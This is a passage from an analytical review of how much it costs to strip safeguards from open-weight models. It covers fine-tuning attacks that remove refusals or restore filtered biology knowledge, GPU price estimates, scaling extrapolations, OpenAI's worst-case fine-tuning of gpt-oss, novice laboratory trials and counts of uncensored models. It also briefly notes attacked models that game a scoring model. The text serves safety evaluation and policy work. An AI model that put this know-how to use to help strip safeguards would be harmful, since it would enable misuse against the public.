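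The best of the three defended Llama models scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for the undefended Llama baseline. That difference is too small to interpret. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the number of examples in each training step, the baseline's score changed by 0.022, more than four times as much. The comparison also mixes versions, since the baseline was Llama 3.1 and the defended models were built on Llama 3. Each test used only 100 questions. Every attack used the same learning rate, so the ranking doesn't show how the models would compare if the attacker tuned it for each model.

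Dahlgren and Muhamed also publish the safety and capability curves behind the scores. Some models lose capability during the attack and then partly regain it, which testing only before and after the attack would miss. The integral includes those changes but doesn't show when they happened, so the curves are more useful than the ranking for estimating an attack's cost.

### What a study needs to report

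Readers can compare the costs in two studies only if both give enough detail about the attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ask for the scale of the released weights, the parts of the model that the attacker trained, the optimiser and the amount of tuning. A full report would include:

- any change the attacker made to the weights before training, and which weights the attacker then trained;
- the source of the training data, the number of different examples, and the total tokens including repeats;
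- the optimiser, batch size, learning rate and schedule;
- the test and threshold that defined success, and how much general ability the model had to keep;
- the same results for an undefended control, tuned just as carefully;
- the outcome of every repeat, with unsuccessful runs marked as "more than N steps";
- the cost of the best run, and the total cost of all the runs used to find it;
- the curves for harmfulness and general ability over the whole attack.

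## Estimates of the cost in money, skill and time

To put a price on an attack, one needs the number of training tokens, the size of the model and the cost of renting chips. Training a language model takes roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes its predictions, and about four more when the training program works out how to change the weights. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens. With full fine-tuning, that comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining took about 2.3 × 10²².

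### The price of one long attack

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of processor used for most AI training). An H200 rented for about $6.88 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the attack would cost about $234. Another estimate from 2026 is about $200.

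The difference between the two figures is smaller than the uncertainty in either. The H100, an older chip with the same processing speed but less memory, cost $2.95 an hour, so an attacker who could fit the job onto H100s would pay about $100. Reported prices also vary by source. In mid-October, H100s cost $2.74 an hour in transactions, but the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The chips in this attack ran at about a tenth of their rated speed, so someone who used them more efficiently could probably pay much less.

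The filtered models still hadn't matched the unfiltered one when this attack ended, so $234 is a lower limit on the cost of completing it. A different attack can be much cheaper. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retrained one of the same filtered models on fewer than 1,200 questions. Even if each question were 300 tokens long, that would take two or three minutes on one H200 and cost less than a dollar.

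The developer's costs were higher. Filtering the training data took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $8,500 at November prices. This cost depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it matters less to a developer training a large model.

Removing refusals takes less computing than teaching a model biology. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the computing that several such attacks took on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The paper's own attacks took 1 to 1.83 GPU-hours, and those in earlier papers took 0.38 to 1.08. For comparison, it also lists instruction tuning, which turns a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) into an assistant. Someone who does this without adding any refusal training gets a compliant model and has no safeguard to remove. The table gives prices for some of these runs at the rates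 for 28 November.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 1.50 | H200 | $10 |
| Removing refusals from Ministral-8B by reinforcement learning | 1.83 | H200 | $13 |
| Training a filtered model on 305 million tokens of biology papers | 34 | H200 | $234 |
| Instruction tuning an 8-billion-parameter base model (Tulu 3) | 500 | H100 | $1,475 |
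| Instruction tuning a 7-billion-parameter base model (InfinityInstruct) | 1,024 | H100 | $3,021 |

Feng and colleagues use the gap to explain why attackers prefer to tamper with a finished assistant. The gap also limits what a refusal safeguard can achieve. If the developer has released the base model too, as many do, no refusal safeguard on a model of this size can raise the price of a compliant assistant above a few thousand dollars.

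### How fast the price falls

Attackers can wait for computing to get cheaper. If the cost of breaking a safeguard falls by a factor of r each year, and it must still be at least B after t years, then the safeguard needs to start at

cost today = B × rᵗ

Suppose a developer wants its safeguards to hold for three years against people with $10,000 to spend, while society prepares other defences. One plausible value of r, the factor by which the cost of an attack falls each year, is 1.4, which allows only for better hardware. Another is 4.2 (3 × 1.4), which also assumes that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year.

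| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years | Time for a cost to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | never |
| 1.4 times | $27,000 | 6.8 years |
| 4.2 times | $741,000 | 1.6 years |
| 15 times | $34 million | 10 months |

The long attack on the filtered models would have to become more than 100 times as expensive to meet even the $27,000 requirement.

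Newer evidence supports a hardware rate near 1.4, at least over the long run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that chip performance per dollar of purchase price grows by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. Rental prices fell at a similar rate for a while. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, an hour on an H100 cost $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in November 2025. The price therefore fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

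Prices then stopped falling. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip market, also put the H100 at $2.80 in March 2026, and its latest figure is $2.82. H200 prices rose by 143% between January and October 2026, according to figures from the investment firm a16z in a Chinese news report, 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). An attacker who decided in January to wait for a cheaper H200 would have paid more than twice as much by October. Demand for computing grew faster than supply, although most market observers had expected rents to fall steeply, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recounts. The oldest chips did get cheaper. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, their median price fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while that of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45.

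The shortage may not last. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that publishes chip prices, puts the hourly price of an H200 on a five-year contract at 44% of the hourly price on a one-month contract. The long-term prices are analysts' estimates, not actual offers. They imply that in the fourth and fifth years an H200 will rent for about a third of what it costs now, which means the price would fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A developer who planned on a factor of 1.4 would be making a reasonable guess about the long run, but could easily be wrong about any particular year.

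The 4.2 rate is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates under which the computing needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, a 2.8- to 4-fold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual fall at severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The last row of the table combines a tenfold annual fall with Epoch AI's hardware rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher rate. At that rate, a safeguard would need to cost about $7 billion to break today. No safeguard on a small model could reach that figure, because training a replacement would be far cheaper.

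These estimates all measure how much less computing it takes to train a new model to a given level. Part of the reduction comes from better model designs and pretraining data, which don't help much with fine-tuning weights released three years ago. The 4.2 rate therefore better describes how fast the cost of training a replacement model falls than how fast tampering gets cheaper. For tampering, the hardware rate is a sensible starting point.

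However, no steady rate of cost decline accounts for the discovery of a better attack. The long attack on a filtered model cost $234, and the short one cost less than a dollar. The comparison is loose, but if cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same reduction would take about 16 years.

### Extrapolating to larger models

Most open-weight models that anyone worries about are much larger than 6.9 billion parameters. A simple rule for extrapolating from a small model to a large one is

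C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the measured cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the predicted cost for a model with N parameters. If an attack takes the same number of tokens at every size, k is 1, because the computing per token grows in proportion to the model. If larger models need more tokens, k is above 1. If they relearn from fewer, it is below 1.

Glarou and Jaggi don't calculate k, but their smallest and largest models allow a rough estimate. The largest has 9.1 times as many parameters as the smallest, and undoing document filtering on it took about 7.0 times as much computing. Then

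k = ln 7.0 / ln 9.1 ≈ 0.9

For DETER, which suppresses a subject during pretraining, the tokens rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. The ratio of costs is 9.1 × 2.09/0.39, or about 49, and k is about 1.8.

An estimate from two points can't show whether the rule holds between them, and for DETER it doesn't hold very well. Between successive model sizes, k is 1.3, 2.4 and 1.4. Without the largest model, which had weaker suppression, k is 1.9, so the change in settings probably doesn't explain the high value. However, that estimate covers an even narrower range of sizes. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested give a k between 0.7 and 1.2, which is closer to the figure for filtering.

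The absolute costs in the DETER experiments are also trivial. The most expensive attack in this calculation would cost about 25 cents, assuming the same speed and price as the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Glarou and Jaggi caution that their results don't establish the same trend for larger models or for genuinely hazardous knowledge.

With those reservations, the table starts from $234 at 6.9 billion parameters and applies three values of k.

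| Parameters | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | $1,900 | $2,400 | $15,000 |
| 1 trillion | $21,000 | $34,000 | $1.8 million |

If k is 0.9, attacking even a trillion-parameter filtered model costs less than the $27,000 needed to keep out an attacker with a $10,000 budget for three years at the hardware rate. If k is 1.8, attacking the trillion-parameter model costs more than the $741,000 needed at the faster rate, but attacking the 70-billion-parameter model still costs less than $27,000. The high value comes from a method that O'Brien and colleagues didn't use, so the last column doesn't apply to ordinary filtering. Still, that column is a fairly good reason to measure k on larger models, because a method with a high k could look useless at the sizes researchers can afford to train but be worth having in the larger models that matter.

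The rule also treats all parameters alike, while many of the largest open-weight models use only some of them for each token. Ornn cites gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion. Under the formula of six operations per parameter, training it on one token takes less arithmetic than training the 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance*. The attacker still needs more chips to hold all the weights in memory, but the cost may be much closer to that of a small model than the total parameter count suggests.

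### What the rental price leaves out

Computing is only one part of what an attacker spends. A fuller account is

total cost = data + labour + n × (computing + checking)

where n is the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data is free and that an attacker spends 40 hours setting up the attack, at $75 an hour. The attacker then makes five attempts at $234 each and spends two hours checking each result.

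| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Labour | $3,000 |
| Computing | $1,170 |
| Checking | $750 |
| Total | $4,920 |

A safeguard that doubled the computing for each attempt would raise the total cost by only 24%, while an assistant that reduced the setup from 40 hours to 4 would lower it by 55%. For models of this size, a study that measures only computing may be measuring one of the smaller expenses.

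Data can be free or very expensive, depending on the safeguard. Researchers can apply to use the collection of biology papers from the long attack, but anyone else would have to assemble their own. Removing refusals takes less data, and reinforcement learning reduces the requirement further. Feng and colleagues needed harmful questions and a second model to score the answers, but no example answers. This works because the model already knows enough to produce answers worth rewarding. It would probably do little for a filtered model, which would still need a source for the missing facts.

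Checking the result may be harder than producing it, and cheaper chips don't make the checking easier. Feng and colleagues report that in extreme cases the attacked model learned to write answers that the scoring model rated highly but people judged not to be dangerous, so they used a different model for the final evaluation. An attacker who relied on the score alone might stop too early with a model that only sounded helpful. An expert can catch this by reading the answers, but a novice can't, and novices are the people a hazardous model would help most. In a subject that requires laboratory work, even an expert may not be sure of an answer without trying it.

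Attackers also risk being caught, which matters more to some than to others. Renting chips leaves a payment record, applying for a restricted dataset requires giving a name, and an expert who is asked for help becomes a witness. This would worry someone planning a crime, but they could avoid most of the risk by downloading a copy of the model that a hobbyist without that worry has already modified.

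### How much expertise AI agents can replace

The labour figure is the most likely to fall quickly, because fine-tuning is ordinary machine-learning engineering, which AI companies are trying hard to automate. An AI agent, which can write code, run it and correct its mistakes, could do much of the setup and the search for good settings. An agent from a company that monitors its customers might refuse to help with an obviously harmful project, but the same work on harmless data looks like any other fine-tuning job. A capable open-weight agent that someone had already tampered with wouldn't refuse even the obviously harmful project.

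AI agents are a particular threat to defences that depend on attackers not knowing how to undo them. Undoing SpecDef, which makes training unstable by stretching some of the weights, takes little compute, but the attacker has to understand why training keeps failing. If an agent could diagnose the problem, SpecDef would lose most of its value against people who lack that expertise. Filtering the training data should hold up better, since the attacker still has to obtain the missing material. An agent that can search the web may help with that too, but only if the material is online and the agent can recognise it.

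A good way to measure an agent's effect would be to ask novices to restore a protected model's knowledge of a harmless subject, let half of them use an agent, and record how many succeed and how long they take. The difference between the two groups would show how much of the labour cost the agent removes. Testing the agent alone would be cheaper and, if it succeeded, would show that a novice's lack of skill is no longer an obstacle. If it failed, it might still greatly help someone who could tell it where it was going wrong.

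### Hours of expert effort

People who test the safeguards on closed models often count the hours experts spend before they find a jailbreak that works. This includes the time spent on failed attempts and on searching for an approach, which the GPU-hours for the successful run leave out. The experts also choose their own methods, so the result depends less on whether the researchers thought of the best attack. For a safeguard on open weights, a study could give several experts the model, a fixed computing budget and a harmless capability to recover as a stand-in for a dangerous one, then report the hours and money each expert used. An expert who hadn't succeeded after N hours, when the study ended, would be recorded as "more than N hours".

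The study should publish every participant's time rather than the average, because the first person to succeed can share the result with everyone else. Suppose that 200 people each need 1,000 hours on average, and that each has the same chance of success in every hour of work. The first success will come after about 1,000/200 = 5 hours. If instead the work takes everyone at least 800 hours, for example because they all have to assemble the same large dataset, the first success can't come before then. The average could be 1,000 hours in both cases. It is more useful to the developer of a closed model, who can patch each jailbreak.

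The time an attack takes also depends on the attacker's skill. A specialist in fine-tuning might need an afternoon to break a safeguard that would take a competent programmer a month, so the study has to describe who took part. Its result will go out of date as AI agents improve.

A price would combine the hours, the computing and the failed attempts into one figure. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer tracks the price of jailbreaks, and something similar could work for open weights. A developer could offer a reward for restoring a model's knowledge of a harmless stand-in subject and raise it until somebody claimed it. The winning amount would be an upper limit on what that person needed to be paid. It would overstate the cost for people who enjoy the work enough to do it for free. It would also leave out the risk of arrest, because restoring a harmless subject for a reward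 is legal.

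## Worst-case tests before release and evidence from models in use

A developer can decide whether to release a model without knowing what an attack would cost. It can assume that someone will attack the model, carry out such an attack itself before release, and test what the attacked model can do. If even the attacked model would be little use for serious harm, it hardly matters how easily others could produce it.

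### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't train an equally capable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played this attacker, using the same training software that the company uses for its own reasoning models.

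They removed the refusals by reinforcement learning. A program gave higher scores to answers that complied with unsafe requests, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. After only mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, by training it on specialist tasks with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, by training it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

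OpenAI has an absolute standard for such results, called High capability. A model meets this standard in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. Removing the refusals greatly raised the score on a test of long written answers, where the released model had scored zero because it always refused. The fine-tuned model passed the approximate expert score of 20% but still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was roughly level with the best of the other open-weight models on two tests, slightly ahead on another, and clearly ahead on the last. In further tests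 with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it matched o3 on average and scored three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which gpt-oss had already practised extensively before release. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

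OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. The researchers expected the release to add slightly to the biological capability already available, and the company published the weights.

Before release, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out all but one, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with other models, but not how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds for High capability.

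### Assuming that the safeguard fails

A resistance test measures how much training it takes to make a model harmful enough for the attacker's purpose. A worst-case test measures how harmful the model can get after a great deal of training. OpenAI's conclusion would have been the same whether the refusals took ten training steps to remove or ten thousand, as long as the imagined attacker had the resources to do it.

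If the worst case is mild, a developer can justify a release without any tamper resistance. If it is serious, the developer has to find out how many people could reach it, so the cost of an attack matters. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, which suggests that an attacker with far less than a million dollars could have gained much of it.

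A worst-case test measures only the worst case that the testers manage to produce. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the documents they had filtered out might have made the model more capable. METR adds a case it was not asked to consider, in which a biology company retrains the model at great expense for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated their worst cases and overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead.

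The study also gives a rare result on pretraining data filtering in a large commercial model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and used about half as much of several other biology datasets. Its closed model o4-mini had similar general ability but was trained without that reduction. Yet when the researchers removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the reduction. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the success of *Deep Ignorance* and suggest that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Halving some biology datasets is a much milder step than removing nearly every document that uses the relevant technical terms.

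### Few developers have repeated the test

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Thinking Machines has since reported doing this with its two Inkling models. It trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested these versions on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company says they gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, but its post gives no scores. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The post describes training the models only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at the harmful tasks, so the test it describes is less demanding than OpenAI's.

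Governments have tested newer and more capable open-weight models, but generally without tampering with them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI left the model's own safeguards in place and describes its misuse results as a lower bound. On biology questions, it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Because CAISI did not test malicious fine-tuning, its assessment falls short of the standard for worst-case assessments in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

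Whether a test leaves a model's safeguards on matters less when the model doesn't refuse anyway. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused during ten long tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. In tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, the model didn't refuse any tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An attacker has no refusals to remove for tasks like these, so making refusals tamper-resistant wouldn't help. Even without refusals, the capability scores may be too low. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models because nobody tuned the models for those tests.

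The UK institute's work on filtered protein models did include tampering, but those are small specialist models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a closer parallel to OpenAI's test, though for a closed model. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of its newest model, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused to help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every such request in the test. The developer of an open-weight model could give testers the same access, but would have to make any corrections before publishing the weights.

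### A comparison that keeps moving

A test that compares a new model with existing ones can give a different result a month later. On a benchmark of developing attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and the weights of Kimi K3 came out in late July. A model released in early July with a score of 32% would have been eight points ahead of any other downloadable model. The same model released in August would have added nothing by this measure, although it would have been just as useful to an attacker.

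Open-weight models have become much better at attacking networks since the gpt-oss study. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable closed models. This simulation differs from OpenAI's and has no defenders trying to stop the attack. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in.

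Biology may have changed in a similar way. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model from July 2025, as having High capability in biology. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. Overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but there is a good chance that people can now download a model that OpenAI would have classed as High in 2025. A developer could truthfully say that releasing another such model adds little risk, even though the model is not harmless.

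Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on a shifting baseline and internal standards. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's researchers had foreseen part of this problem, warning that a series of releases could gradually reach a High level without any one of them looking like a large step. They advised developers to consider absolute risk too. Judging absolute risk requires a fixed threshold, ideally a public one.

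### Novices in a laboratory

All of these biology tests measure what a model can answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined what people can do with the answers, using a randomised trial of 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks chosen to represent a virology project, such as keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth. They received training only in safety and the basics of using AI models.

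Half of the participants could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
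|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three central tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. Biology experts and people with a record of accurate predictions had forecast that the models would more than double the success rate.

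With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. The combined results suggested that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with language models than without reached the step. Those with language models also finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average.

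The models in the trial belonged to a generation that outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks were a poor guide to how much the models would help a beginner. Participants struggled most with a task that required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, because the models often made mistakes that an expert might have noticed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense because the work depends on seeing what healthy cells look like and how to handle equipment. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

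By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 novices working at computers on written questions, coding and other digital tasks, including several benchmarks that developers use. Such a study can measure how much a model helps someone answer a question, but not whether that person could put the answer into practice in a laboratory.

### From a recovered score to dangerous help

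An attack by Che and colleagues raised an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 57%. This is good evidence that the safeguard failed and the knowledge is accessible again. Concluding that the attack restored a dangerous capability would also require knowing that the model answers open questions accurately, and that a novice can ask the right questions, recognise the errors and do the physical work. The trial suggests that much of a model's apparent ability can fail to carry over to what a novice can do, even when its test results are far stronger than 57% on a multiple-choice test where answers can be guessed.

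The trial also gives a rough idea of how much harm a perfect safeguard could have prevented. For the three central tasks, the pooled estimate is that models make success 1.32 times as likely (interval 0.69 to 2.35). If 1,000 similar novices attempted those tasks, about 66 would succeed with the internet alone and about 87 with the models, so keeping the models from everyone would prevent about 21 successes. The interval runs from 20 fewer successes with models to 89 more. Tamper resistance on a single open-weight model would prevent fewer, since people could use another one.

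These numbers don't apply directly to current models, which are much more capable than those available when the trial ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case, partly because better interfaces and practice could help people get more out of a model. Real projects would be harder in other respects, since the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials. The trial still offers some indirect support for the decision to release gpt-oss, at least as far as novices are concerned, because the participants used models that included o3, which beat the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's own biology tests.

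A low score after an attack is still reassuring, but if the attack restores a high score, the next step should be a more realistic test, ideally with human participants.

### Counting the modified copies

Once a model is in use, researchers can look for tampering directly. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) estimated that Hugging Face had about 7,000 models that people had explicitly modified to lack safeguards. The estimate comes from a simple keyword search, so it depends on how people label their uploads.

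*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a broader search that collected 17,104 candidates. The newest and most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates and identified 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. If Casper's search returned the same ratio of originals to copies, about 2,000 of his 7,000 models would be original modifications.

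10a Labs didn't check the sorting by hand, so nobody knows how accurate it is. The count also leaves out other hosting sites and private copies. About 41% of the uploads were models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good home computer but are far less capable than the largest open-weight models. All of the counts concern refusals, so they don't measure how many people have restored knowledge that a developer had filtered out or unlearned.

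*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from CTC at West Point, a US research centre on terrorism, reports that outsiders have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release. Someone has also stripped them from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of modified versions of gpt-oss followed its release. The premise that nobody shares a tampered model is therefore false, at least where the tampering removes ordinary refusals. Once one copy is shared, the original cost of tampering is irrelevant to everyone who can use that copy.

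The count by 10a Labs also contains something close to a natural experiment on how effort affects tampering. Until November 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free program made it possible with a single command. The number of new modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Other things changed during those months too, including the supply of good models to modify. Still, this is some of the best evidence that the effort required affects how many people tamper.

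The new program seems to have had much less effect on how many people use modified models. 10a Labs also counted publicly shared applications built to run on these models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 each month in late 2025. Most of that growth came before the new program, when ready-made copies were becoming easier to install. These developers seem to have been held back by the difficulty of finding and running a copy, rather than the difficulty of making one.

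Hosting sites have more influence than the total number of copies would suggest. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but the researchers say other people's copies of that account's models remain in circulation.

### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generation. The Internet Watch Foundation, quoted by Casper, observed that people who generate child sexual abuse images prefer open-source models because these run offline, where nobody can moderate them. Casper and colleagues add that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for this. This misuse needs no laboratory and no expertise beyond running the model, so a safeguard that made such a generator hard to obtain could prevent harm directly.

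Evidence about modified language models is less direct. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use them and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their creators designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The count doesn't show whether the applications worked, how many people used them, or whether anyone used them in an attack.

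Terrorism is even harder to connect to tampering. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, with links to more than 70 deaths, but these cases aren't limited to open-weight models, let alone modified ones. Its tests, described in *Guardrails Under Test*, suggest why a plotter might not bother to tamper. The organisation put nearly 2,500 prompts about terrorism to 27 models, and claiming to be a researcher instead of declaring a harmful purpose raised the rate of compliance from 17% to 42%. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing the safeguards clearly increases compliance, but for many requests a plotter could get an answer with less effort by lying about their purpose.

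The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as yet to happen. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* warns against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. The absence does provide some evidence, though weak, that such attacks are difficult whatever help the models give. It is much weaker evidence about models released this summer, because a serious project takes time and, as CTC at West Point notes, arrests and prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier.

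### Tampering and deterrence that leave no trace

Someone who removes a model's safeguards on their own computer and never shares the result won't appear in any count. The people with the worst intentions have the most reason to keep quiet, so public uploads probably overrepresent hobbyists. Models with restored hazardous knowledge are probably even less likely to be shared publicly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An investigator would then see only the attack on the closed model.

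People deterred by a safeguard are just as hard to observe. Someone who gives up after failing twice to fine-tune a model doesn't upload anything or get arrested. If 1,000 people have given up this way, tamper resistance has been a great success, but the number of modified copies online could be the same as if nobody had given up. A survey or an experiment with paid volunteers could estimate how many people give up at a given level of difficulty, but volunteers trying to restore a model's knowledge of a harmless subject might not persist as long as someone with a grievance.

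The largest gap is that most of the modified models in these counts had ordinary refusal training, which developers never designed to survive fine-tuning. Its rapid failure is therefore weak evidence about stronger safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that no developer of open-weight models has convincingly demonstrated refusals that nobody can remove without destroying the model's abilities. Nobody can observe how long a more resistant safeguard lasts in practice until a developer uses one in a model that many people want.

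When that happens, the time before a working modified copy appears will be easy to misread. A safeguard might seem to last for months because it is strong, because few people wanted the model, or because an equally capable model without the safeguard was available. To separate these explanations, a developer could release two versions of the same model on the same day, only one of them with the safeguard. Both would have a harmless restriction, such as a refusal to discuss beekeeping, and the developer would offer the same reward for removing it from either version. If the restriction blocked a dangerous capability instead, people who wanted to misuse the model would take the version without the safeguard.
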